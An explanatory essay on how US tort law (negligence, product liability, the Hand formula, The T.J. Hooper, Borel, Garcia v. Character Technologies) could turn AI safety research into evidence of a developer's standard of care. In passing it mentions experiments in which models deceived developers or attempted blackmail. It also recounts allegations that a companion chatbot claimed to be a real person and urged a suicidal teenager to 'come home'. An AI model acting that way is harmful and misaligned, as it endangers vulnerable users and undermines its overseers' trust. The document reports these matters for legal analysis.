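# Courts, tort liability and the standard of care as a route for AI alignment research

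## How courts judge whether a developer was careful enough

When an AI system injures someone who then sues the company that built it, an American court will usually have to decide whether the company was as careful as a reasonably careful developer would have been in the same situation. Such suits fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money or a court order. Judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. It applies to new technologies without any new statute.

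AI safety research can become evidence in such a case. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, publish experiments on how models go wrong and how to prevent it. The person suing might use one of these papers to show that the developer could have known of a danger, or that a workable precaution existed. The developer might use another to show that the precaution would have done little.

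The most important claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the reasonable care one owed to the injured person. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, may also apply, but courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

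### The four elements of negligence

A claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. Many of the families suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have sued in California, where jurors receive these elements in the wording of *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), one of the Judicial Council of California's model civil jury instructions.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. In California everyone owes others ordinary care by default, and a court makes an exception only where public policy clearly supports one. The judge weighs, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was linked to the injury, and how much a duty would burden the defendant and the community. An important exception for AI is that a company generally has no duty to guard against purely economic loss. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer,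 Ramakrishnan points out, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer under present doctrine. Courts would then have no negligence claim in which to consider research on AI fraud. Courts are also reluctant to hold one person liable for another's wrongdoing, and it remains unclear when a developer must guard against criminal use of its model.

The jury decides whether there was a breach, meaning that the defendant's conduct fell below the level of care the law requires, called the standard of care. On this question, California courts instruct jurors only to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's place.

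Judges and juries both consider foreseeability. In deciding whether the developer owed a duty, the judge asks whether this kind of carelessness tends to cause this kind of harm. The jury considers foreseeability for the particular defendant and injury. Elizabeth Och, who wrote *Negligence & AI*, a lawyer's guide to the new suits, thinks the central question will often be whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the category of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the exact outcome. Research can help answer that question. For example, a study showing that chatbots tend to agree with users' false beliefs identifies a category of risk, though it can't predict what will happen to any one user.

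Causation is harder to prove, because the claimant must tie the injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct and not just to the product. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety testing and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The claimant has to show that the missing tests would have made a difference, for instance by leading the developer to find the problem and hold the model back. Courts often ease this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Other courts go less far, but they tend to be more lenient on causation when the evidence of breach is strong.

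The last element, damage, is simplest to show when someone has been physically injured or has lost property. Negligence law compensates purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

### Defective products

Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025) defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's own design or from other units of the same product. AI models seldom have this kind of defect because their faults usually appear in every copy. The claims that matter for AI are design defect, meaning a fault in the product's plan, and failure to warn.

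The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The maker can be liable under this test even if it took reasonable care, which is known as strict liability. The test suits a claim by a user whose chatbot encourages suicide, but it is a poor fit for claims by bystanders. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 federal appeals ruling against people injured by a weapon that a third party had made from fertiliser. They lost because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect.

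The other test is risk-utility, which California calls risk-benefit. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. The test is close to negligence in substance, but in California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the harm, the burden shifts to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

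Of the product liability claims, failure to warn is the one to which published science is most directly relevant, because it depends on what the maker knew or could have known. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed defendants to present "state of the art" evidence, meaning evidence that nobody could have known of the risk from the science available when the company sold the product.

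Ramakrishnan thinks many scholars underrate the gaps in product liability. It covers products that a company has sold or distributed, so it does not cover harm from a model that is stolen from the developer's servers or used only inside the company. "Design" is also sometimes the wrong word for what went wrong, because training is an automated search for a model's internal settings, and the failure may lie in too little testing or in staff who did not watch for misuse. Work on securing model weights or supervising AI agents inside a laboratory will therefore be relevant mostly to negligence.

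### What counts as evidence of reasonable care

Och expects courts to piece together the standard of care from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, because there is no single federal benchmark for AI.

Custom, meaning what firms in an industry ordinarily do, is the most familiar kind of evidence. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, published on NMOneSource, following industry customs or standards is evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive", because a whole industry can be behind. California is stricter still in design-defect cases for the same reason. According to the law firm Severson's digest of a 2018 California Supreme Court ruling, a maker generally cannot use custom to show that it acted reasonably, though custom may bear on whether another design was feasible and what it would have cost.

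Courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A developer therefore takes a serious legal risk if it omits a safeguard that most other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have adopted. If none of them has adopted a safeguard, whether omitting it is negligent is still open to argument.

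A statute can also set the standard of care. If a defendant broke a safety law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court may treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, a statutory rule becomes the civil standard "only because the court accepts it". A defendant who complied with regulations can usually still be found negligent, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

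A developer can cite its own policies, such as a testing protocol, as proof of care, but a claimant can cite them as promises the developer failed to keep. Och advises companies to write policies they can carry out.

Research can reach a jury through any of these channels, often indirectly. A technical standard may incorporate it, or a developer may commit in its safety policy to running a test that outside researchers devised. An expert witness may also explain to the jury what a paper found and what a careful company would have done about it.

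### The Hand formula

Lawyers' short test for when a missing precaution is negligent comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals ruling by the Second Circuit about a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944 the barge broke from its moorings in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner could recover in full from the companies whose men had mishandled the mooring lines.

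Judge Learned Hand thought not. An owner's duty, he wrote, depends on the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would avert and L the size of the loss, then leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L.

In a hypothetical case, a developer could run a safeguard that costs $2 million a year. Without it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a harm costing $500 million, which is an expected loss of $5 million a year. The safeguard would halve that chance and so avert $2.5 million a year in expected loss. Because this is more than the safeguard costs, the developer is negligent under Hand's formula if it goes without it.

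The margin is thin, and one published finding could reverse the answer.

| Finding | Burden per year | Annual chance of harm without the safeguard | Cut in that chance | Expected loss averted | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | $2m | 1% | half | $2.5m | yes |
| The harm is rarer than developers feared | $2m | 0.6% | half | $1.5m | no |
| Attackers often get round the safeguard | $2m | 1% | a quarter | $1.25m | no |
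| Attackers often get round it, but a cheaper version works equally well | $1m | 1% | a quarter | $1.25m | yes |
| The safeguard also blocks $1m of legitimate use | $3m | 1% | half | $2.5m | no |

If the other figures stay at their starting values, the answer changes once the annual chance falls below 0.8 per cent, or once the safeguard removes less than 40 per cent of the risk. As the last row shows, the burden includes more than engineering costs. A filter that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen may also hinder biologists, and their loss counts as part of the burden.

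A court should apply the formula to what the developer knew or should have known when it acted, so a paper that appears after the injury cannot make an earlier decision careless. The paper can still be relevant to later decisions, because a company that serves a model from its own computers is continually deciding whether to keep offering it unchanged.

Juries seldom calculate like this. Hand himself put no numbers into his formula. He considered the crowded harbour, the short January days and the haste of wartime traffic, and held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours. California's general negligence instruction contains no arithmetic. The state's risk-benefit instruction lists the factors and leaves the weighing to the jurors. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* describes negligent design as the same balance of likelihood and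 gravity of harm against the burden of an effective precaution, also without figures. The formula is better understood as a guide to which facts matter, and safety researchers try to measure those facts too, however roughly.

### From a published finding to a change in practice

Research can influence developers through the courts only if several steps all happen. Someone must publish a finding that makes the danger known or knowable, and a safeguard must become feasible. An expert must then explain both to a court, the court must rely on that explanation, and other developers must change what they do.

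Publication alone may not make a danger "knowable". For a failure-to-warn claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires that the maker knew of the risk, or could have known of it from knowledge "generally accepted in the scientific community" at the time. It adds that a minority view is not enough, even if it has recognised scientific support. A single new paper will rarely meet this test. Ramakrishnan notes, for instance, that researchers still dispute what to conclude from experiments in which models deceived their developers or attempted blackmail. The test in ordinary negligence is probably easier for plaintiffs to satisfy. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from many experts, together with the companies' own admissions, will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable.

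A developer gains nothing by not having read a finding that the field has accepted. In California cases about product warnings, courts hold a maker to the knowledge of an expert and presume that it has kept up with scientific discoveries. A company that tests its own product may create proof that it knew of a danger, which could expose it to punitive damages (money beyond compensation, to punish or deter). Ramakrishnan regards the resulting incentive not to test as one of tort law's worst effects on AI. Outside research can weaken that incentive, because a company gains much less by not testing if an independent group publishes the same result.

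The safeguard must have been feasible when the developer acted. A method that works on a small model in a university laboratory may fail on a commercial one, or may make it refuse so many harmless requests that nobody would use the product. Researchers who report costs and false alarms alongside success rates give a court much more useful evidence than those who report only that a method works, though that evidence may help the defence.

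An expert must then present the finding in court, if the judge admits the testimony. The jurors will be lay people judging events from several years earlier. Fathom, an AI policy group, objects that the field will have changed so much by then that companies are unlikely to learn anything from the result about what reasonable care should be.

Even with a persuasive expert, a claimant who proves breach can still lose on causation. The hypothetical safeguard discussed earlier halves the risk, which is enough to make omitting it negligent under the Hand formula. But if it would have prevented half of such injuries, the chance that it would have prevented this claimant's injury is 50 per cent, and the ordinary rule requires more than that. The claimant would need either a court willing to relax the rule, as Calabresi was, or evidence of how the safeguard performs in circumstances like those of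 the injury. A study might provide that evidence if it reported results by type of user or attack, rather than only an average success rate.

Many cases will end without a ruling on whether the developer was careful enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. When a jury does decide a case, it usually returns a general verdict, which combines breach and causation in one answer, so other companies have to guess which evidence mattered.

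Developers may still react, since the prospect of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any judge has ruled. Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule lets a company's lawyers argue to its executives that matching or exceeding best practice offers some protection if disaster strikes. The argument weakens as the possible harm exceeds the company's worth. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Spending $10 million on safety reduces the risk to 1 per cent, $50 million reduces it to 0.5 per cent and $200 million to 0.1 per cent. Ramakrishnan uses these figures to show that negligence still rewards extra care under the threat of insolvency, provided that courts give credit for each reduction in risk. A court that followed the Hand formula strictly would require the $200 million programme, because the last $150 million averts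 $800 million in expected loss. But if only that programme counts as reasonable care, the developer's cheapest course is to spend $10 million and accept a 1 per cent chance of ruin, since it can lose no more than its $5 billion.

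## Tugboat radios and asbestos

In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand decided another dispute over sunken barges. The question was whether a tug owner was at fault for not providing radios when most of its competitors did not provide them either. The ruling is the usual authority for the point that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. American judges still rely on it, and a federal court in Wisconsin cited it in 2023 in a suit against Caterpillar.

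### The storm off New Jersey

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were bound from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each towing three barges. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By the next afternoon they were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, its pumps failed, and it sank on 10 March with its cargo of coal, though the crews survived.

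The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast at ten every morning and evening. The evening forecast on 8 March was for winds "becoming fresh to strong". Neither tug received it. Both had radio sets, but these belonged to the masters and were out of order. Hand called them "partly a toy". The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked the sets. Only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest left it to their crews.

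The claimants had unusually good evidence that a working radio would have saved the barges. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Breakwater that afternoon, and the masters who testified had heard the milder morning forecast or something like it. The master of the *Montrose* admitted he would have done the same if he had received a report like the evening one. Hand remarked that courts seldom learn what impartial experts did when they faced the same choice.

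The trial judge had held the tugs unseaworthy, or unfit for their work. He reasoned that the standard of seaworthiness changes "with advancing knowledge" and with new devices of demonstrated worth, according to Casebriefs' summary, *The T.J. Hooper*. The appeal court agreed that the tugs were unseaworthy. Hand wrote that an adequate radio set cost little, worked reasonably well if someone maintained it, and warned crews of dangers they could not learn of otherwise. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

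Lawyers often quote that last line, but Hand did not need it to decide the case. He found that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He only had to conclude that the company that supplied radios was right and the others "too slack". The ruling strongly supports a claimant who can point to one careful competitor, but gives weaker support to one who argues that every company in the industry should have done something none of them did.

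Federal law did not excuse the tugs either. It dealt with radio transmitters, which a ship uses to call for help, and Hand thought it had no bearing on receivers. The barges were themselves unfit for a March gale, so the tugs and barges were jointly liable to the cargo owners, and each tug owed only half the damages for its lost barge.

### What the asbestos makers should have known

*The T.J. Hooper* concerned a precaution, while the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) concerned knowledge of a danger, which the claimant proved largely from published research.

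Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos dust, disabled him. He knew the dust was bad for him but never realised it could kill him. He and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven makers of asbestos insulation for failing to warn him, and died of asbestosis and a related cancer before the trial. Four makers settled, and the trial judge dismissed the case against a fifth. The jury found the other six strictly liable and set damages at $79,436. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict.

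The makers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, but the medical literature made this hard to believe. An English doctor had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924. Reports of the disease among American insulation workers had appeared by 1934, and by the mid-1930s doctors universally accepted that asbestos dust was hazardous. The US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories in 1938, and in 1947 a body of industrial hygienists suggested a limit on dust in the air. In 1965 a team led by I.J. Selikoff published a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union around New York. Almost half of the men they examined had signs of asbestosis, as did over 90 per cent of those with more than forty years in the trade.

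One study in the makers' favour, a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, had found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "relatively safe". But 95 per cent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer than that to show. The survey report also warned that its results did not give a full picture of exposure over many years and recommended ventilation and respirators, and the court used those cautions against the makers.

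Expert witnesses told the jury about the literature. One testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. The makers' own expert then agreed that the danger had been rather common knowledge in the 1930s.

The court held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of the current science, as California courts do. A manufacturer must also test its product as thoroughly as the danger warrants, and may not wait for others to raise "the hue and cry". None of the six makers had ever tested how their insulation affected the people installing it. Three had put cautions on their packages, starting in 1964 or 1966. The court thought these came too late for Borel and gave too little warning. It called the advice to avoid breathing the dust "black humor", because an insulation worker could not avoid it.

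The duty to warn covers only dangers that a maker could reasonably foresee or science could discover. This makes strict liability for failure to warn very close to negligence, and the jury in *Borel* seems to have had trouble telling them apart. It found two of the makers not negligent in failing to warn, yet strictly liable for failing to warn of the same danger. The court called this "puzzling" and let both findings stand. Another manufacturer would have learned little from that verdict about what it ought to do.

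### Dangers that nobody had discovered

Under *Borel*, which applied Texas law, a maker did not have to warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. Other states could decide differently, and New Jersey's highest court gave two different answers within about two years.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), asbestos makers wanted to show that science could not have revealed the hazard when they made their products. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defence to a strict liability claim. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983), the court reasoned that strict liability does not depend on fault, so courts should treat the maker as having known of the danger whatever the state of science at the time.

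The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had discoloured after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a child. Its maker, Lederle, argued that nobody knew of this side effect when it issued its warning literature, and a jury found for the company. The Supreme Court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they knew of, or should have known of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge", in the words of its later ruling in the same case, *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*. It also confined *Beshada* to its facts.

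The narrower rule did not help Lederle much. According to Citeline's report, *Lederle's Knowledge of Declomycin (Tetracycline) Side Effects*, the court found "overwhelming" evidence that the company had enough information to warn doctors by mid-November 1962. Lederle still sold the drug in 1963 without a warning on the label. The case went back for a retrial.

*Beshada* survived only as a rule about asbestos. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the federal district court in New Jersey held that asbestos makers still could not use the defence against strict liability claims, and that singling them out did not violate their right to equal protection. Lower courts took *Beshada* to mean that every asbestos product sold without a warning was automatically defective. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that reading and reversed them in *Becker v. Baron Bros* (1994).

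Most American states that have considered the question follow *Feldman*. The California Supreme Court did so in *Anderson*, the asbestos case in which it admitted state-of-the-art evidence. The court worried, as it had in an earlier ruling on prescription drugs, that companies would be slower to develop new products if they might have to pay for risks that only later science could reveal. European product liability law has its own version of the defence.

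However, a company that must pay even for undiscovered dangers arguably has a strong reason to look for them. This would partly offset the incentive to avoid testing, which Ramakrishnan criticises.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for safety researchers. Under *Beshada*, the claimant does not have to show that anyone had published anything, so the literature is irrelevant to what the maker knew. Under *Feldman*, the dates of publication and acceptance can decide a case. AI developers in most states could therefore defend a failure-to-warn claim by showing that a failure was unknowable. They may find this harder than the asbestos makers did, because alignment researchers often describe a failure years before it hurts anyone. But a prediction in a paper falls well short of the general acceptance that California requires.

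### Which AI findings resemble the radio

The radio was an easy case for a court because it was cheap, on sale and obviously beneficial, and one competitor already supplied it. Few alignment methods are like that. Suppose researchers can detect deception by examining a model's internal activity, but have shown this only on small models that they trained to deceive. Hand wrote of "new and available" devices, and a developer could fairly reply that this method is not yet available.

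The findings most like the tugboat radio are about safeguards that already work in a real product. One example would be a filter that detects when a user is suicidal and offers a crisis line, if a company has run it at scale and someone has published its cost and error rate. A claimant would not need to show that most companies use it, since in the 1932 case it was enough that one towing line had radios.

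Comparative tests could be even more useful. If independent researchers give the same dangerous requests to several companies' models, and some models reliably refuse while others comply, the results show that a safer design was feasible and roughly how much difference it made. The four tows at the Breakwater gave the barge owners similar evidence. The parallel isn't exact, because the models differ in many ways besides the safeguard, and the defence would point this out.

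The AI counterparts of the asbestos studies are findings about danger, such as evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions or that models help with attacks despite their safety training. These findings can matter in court even if nobody knows how to fix the problem. Borel testified that no respirator made in his lifetime could keep the dust out. The asbestos manufacturers were still liable, because a worker who knew the risk could have chosen other work. Research that only documents a failure may therefore help establish a duty to warn users about it.

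Warnings do little for people who never use the product. The court in *Borel* based the duty to warn on a worker's right to decide whether to expose himself, but the victim of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen makes no such decision. For these harms, a court will usually need findings about both the danger and a workable safeguard before it can say what the developer should have done.

The asbestos literature was also much stronger than most AI safety research. It covered four decades and counted people who were already ill. Much alignment research reports how models behave in situations that researchers constructed, and its data include no injured people. Clinical reports on heavy chatbot users are closer to the asbestos studies than are experiments in which a model deceives its developers, although the experiments may concern a larger danger.

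Two details of *Borel* do carry over well. Much of the early evidence came from textile workers, yet the court expected insulation makers to take it seriously and test their own products. An AI developer may likewise struggle to dismiss a flaw on the grounds that researchers found it in a competitor's model, particularly if a quick test would have shown whether its own model had it. The shipyard survey shows the risk of relying on reassuring results. An evaluation made up of short conversations provides little evidence about the effects on someone who talks to a chatbot every night for six months, and if a developer relies on it, plaintiffs may cite the evaluation's stated limitations in court.

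### Professional custom or reasonable care

The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* depends on judges and juries being able to tell when an industry has lagged. For doctors and lawyers, courts mostly avoid that judgment and ask instead whether the defendant followed an established custom of the profession. Where there are several schools of thought, following any one of them is enough, even a minority one. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi considers whether courts should treat AI developers the same way.

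Choi explains that under ordinary reasonableness, a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but would not have to adopt "cutting-edge research", particularly if few practitioners relied on it yet. The radio roughly fits the first description and the deception detector the second.

Choi thinks custom is arguably the better standard for AI. Reasonableness works well where a community shares norms, and he doubts that AI developers share them. Software engineers have tried for decades to define reasonable practice and remain divided. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" in its framework for managing AI risk. Because practices are changing quickly, Choi would rather courts leave room for different approaches than choose among them early.

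Choi does not think this amounts to letting the industry regulate itself. AI experts would have to testify about what the custom is, which would reveal actual safety practices. Courts could still condemn practices that are obviously unacceptable, and he suggests compiling lists of the worst ones, as some organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity. Professional status could also help some claimants, because the rule against recovering purely economic loss, which blocks many negligence claims over AI fraud, does not apply to professional malpractice.

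Still, published research would carry much less weight under a custom standard, because a new finding would count only after practitioners had acted on it. The tug owner of 1928 might well have won under such a standard, since most lines relied on the crew's own radios, but Hand said that an industry "never may set its own tests". Choi notes that the AI developer community is small and that its commercially successful methods are fairly uniform. He offers this as a reason to hope for agreed standards, but it also means that, if custom were the standard, a handful of competing companies could settle by their own behaviour what the law requires of them.

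Even in medicine, courts do not always defer to professional custom. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under forty for glaucoma, and in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Washington Supreme Court held doctors negligent as a matter of law for following that practice. Existing negligence law would not apply the professional standard to AI developers by default, and the case for extending it to them looks weakest where a safeguard is cheap and well tested.

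Whichever standard applies, a court needs to know what the developer did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply *The T.J. Hooper* to safety logs and risk assessments. They propose more broadly that courts treat how an AI system operates as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. The system's safety architecture would stand in for the standard of care, and its ability to predict outcomes for foresight. They do not want the law to treat AI as a person, but they worry that as systems act more independently, companies will find it easier to say that no human choice caused the harm.

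The tugs illustrate why such records matter. Both had radios on board, so an inventory would have shown nothing wrong, but the sets did not work and the owner had never made anyone responsible for checking them. A claimant could use logs to prove a similar failure at an AI company, such as a safeguard that the company announced and then switched off, or a monitor whose alerts nobody read. Logs could not show whether a careful company would have installed a better safeguard. For that, the claimant would still need an expert, and probably the example of a competitor that had installed one.

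## Garcia v. Character Technologies, the first chatbot-death lawsuit

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Her lawyers, in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Other courts can draw mainly on a 49-page ruling from May 2025, in which a federal judge in Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward.

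### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI's users chat with "Characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and grew attached to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told one of the Characters that he could come home to her right then. The chatbot's reply urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

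Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. Garcia alleged that Google declined to release LaMDA in 2021 because of the company's safety and fairness policies. The founders left that November to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the startup with computing power, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

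Many of Garcia's complaints were about the app's design. Characters stuttered, typed "Uhm", displayed the dots that show someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. The app did not verify users' ages, had no reporting mechanism and gave users no way to filter out indecent content. It was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds until August 2024. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

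### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. Her *Order* dismissed only one claim. Garcia (2025) later attached it to her *Testimony of Megan Garcia* before a Senate subcommittee. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective, that anyone had been careless or that the app caused Sewell's death. Garcia would still have had to prove all of that. The defendants could also have asked for summary judgment, in which a judge looks at the evidence and may end a case without a trial.

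The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so strict product liability could not apply. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and lost partly for this reason. But courts have sometimes distinguished content from the thing that delivers it. In 2022 a Florida trial judge held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who alleged that the app distracted drivers. That claim had nothing to do with any idea the app expressed.

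Conway took the same approach. She held that Character.AI was a product in so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, sees the ruling as another sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. But the ruling is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, which other courts are free to reject, and it concerned a consumer app. A court could follow it and still hold that a language model sold to other businesses is not a product.

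The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Conway's distinction is illusory. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is itself part of a developer's expression. The human mannerisms, for example, are hard to separate from what the chatbot writes. Conway listed them among the design choices, but a chatbot's stutter reaches the user only as text. A missing age check is much easier to separate. If other courts adopt the distinction, a study that compares users with and without a particular feature, such as long-term memory, will help claimants more than a collection of disturbing replies.

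The defendants argued that the negligence claim failed because they had no duty to prevent Sewell's suicide. Florida courts usually impose that duty only on those who have taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for treating control of an app as equivalent. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Conway held that releasing Character.AI to the public met this test, pointing to Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers.

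Garcia said the company had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under sixteen. Conway let that claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the law covered the chats. The claim she dismissed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress on Garcia herself. She found that the conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, which typically requires offensive physical contact, and that it was directed at Sewell when his mother was not present.

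### Research as evidence of what Google knew

Garcia relied partly on published research to allege what Google knew. She cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, some of whom had worked at Google. It warned that people readily attribute meaning and intent to machine-generated text. Conway quoted the warning in her summary of the alleged facts.

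It was most relevant to the claim that Google had aided and abetted the startup, which required Garcia to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. Ignoring red flags is not enough. Conway held that the alleged internal reports on LaMDA and employees' research into its dangers made it plausible that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product.

In September 2025 Garcia's lawyers filed a declaration from Gebru, who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google. She pointed to the paper's last paragraph, which warned that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". She stated that Google fired her in December 2020 after she refused to take her name off the paper. The lawyers filed the declaration in a dispute over whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over Shazeer, so it was not yet evidence in a negligence trial.

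A jury might have given the paper less weight than Garcia hoped. Unlike the asbestos studies in *Borel*, it predicted a harm rather than documenting one, and it concerned language models in general. Goldman adds that Google may have believed it or the startup had dealt with the problem after 2021. Evidence of that could have rebutted the inference that Google knew of a defect.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that this could make any company strictly liable when it supplies a model for someone else's app. Conway's reasoning was somewhat narrower. She wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if the startup had only used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the startup had built its app on Google's own architecture, with computing services tailored to its needs. Many frontier developers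 license models to app makers, and it remains unclear how much involvement could make them liable.

### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants mainly argued that the US First Amendment barred every claim because Character.AI's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. If Conway had agreed, the case would have ended before anyone examined how careful the company had been. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, the defendants cited many cases in which courts had dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led to a suicide or killing.

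Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared Characters to video-game characters and to people on social media but, in her view, had not explained how they were alike. Courts protect speech because it expresses something, and she doubted whether a language model's output does. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

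Conway thus left open whether chatbot output is protected. Critics still thought she had gone badly wrong. Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and thinks the harder question is who the speaker is. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was mistaken. Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In July 2025, the court declined to certify an appeal, according to a George Mason University presentation (2026).

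Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide, is the other defence that might stop a chatbot case early. Character Technologies did not raise it against Garcia, according to Pete Furlong, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology who worked on her case. He told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence probably fails for chatbots. The defence is difficult for a chatbot company because its own system writes the replies, though the company can argue that users' prompts shape them, as Sewell's did when he role-played with Characters.

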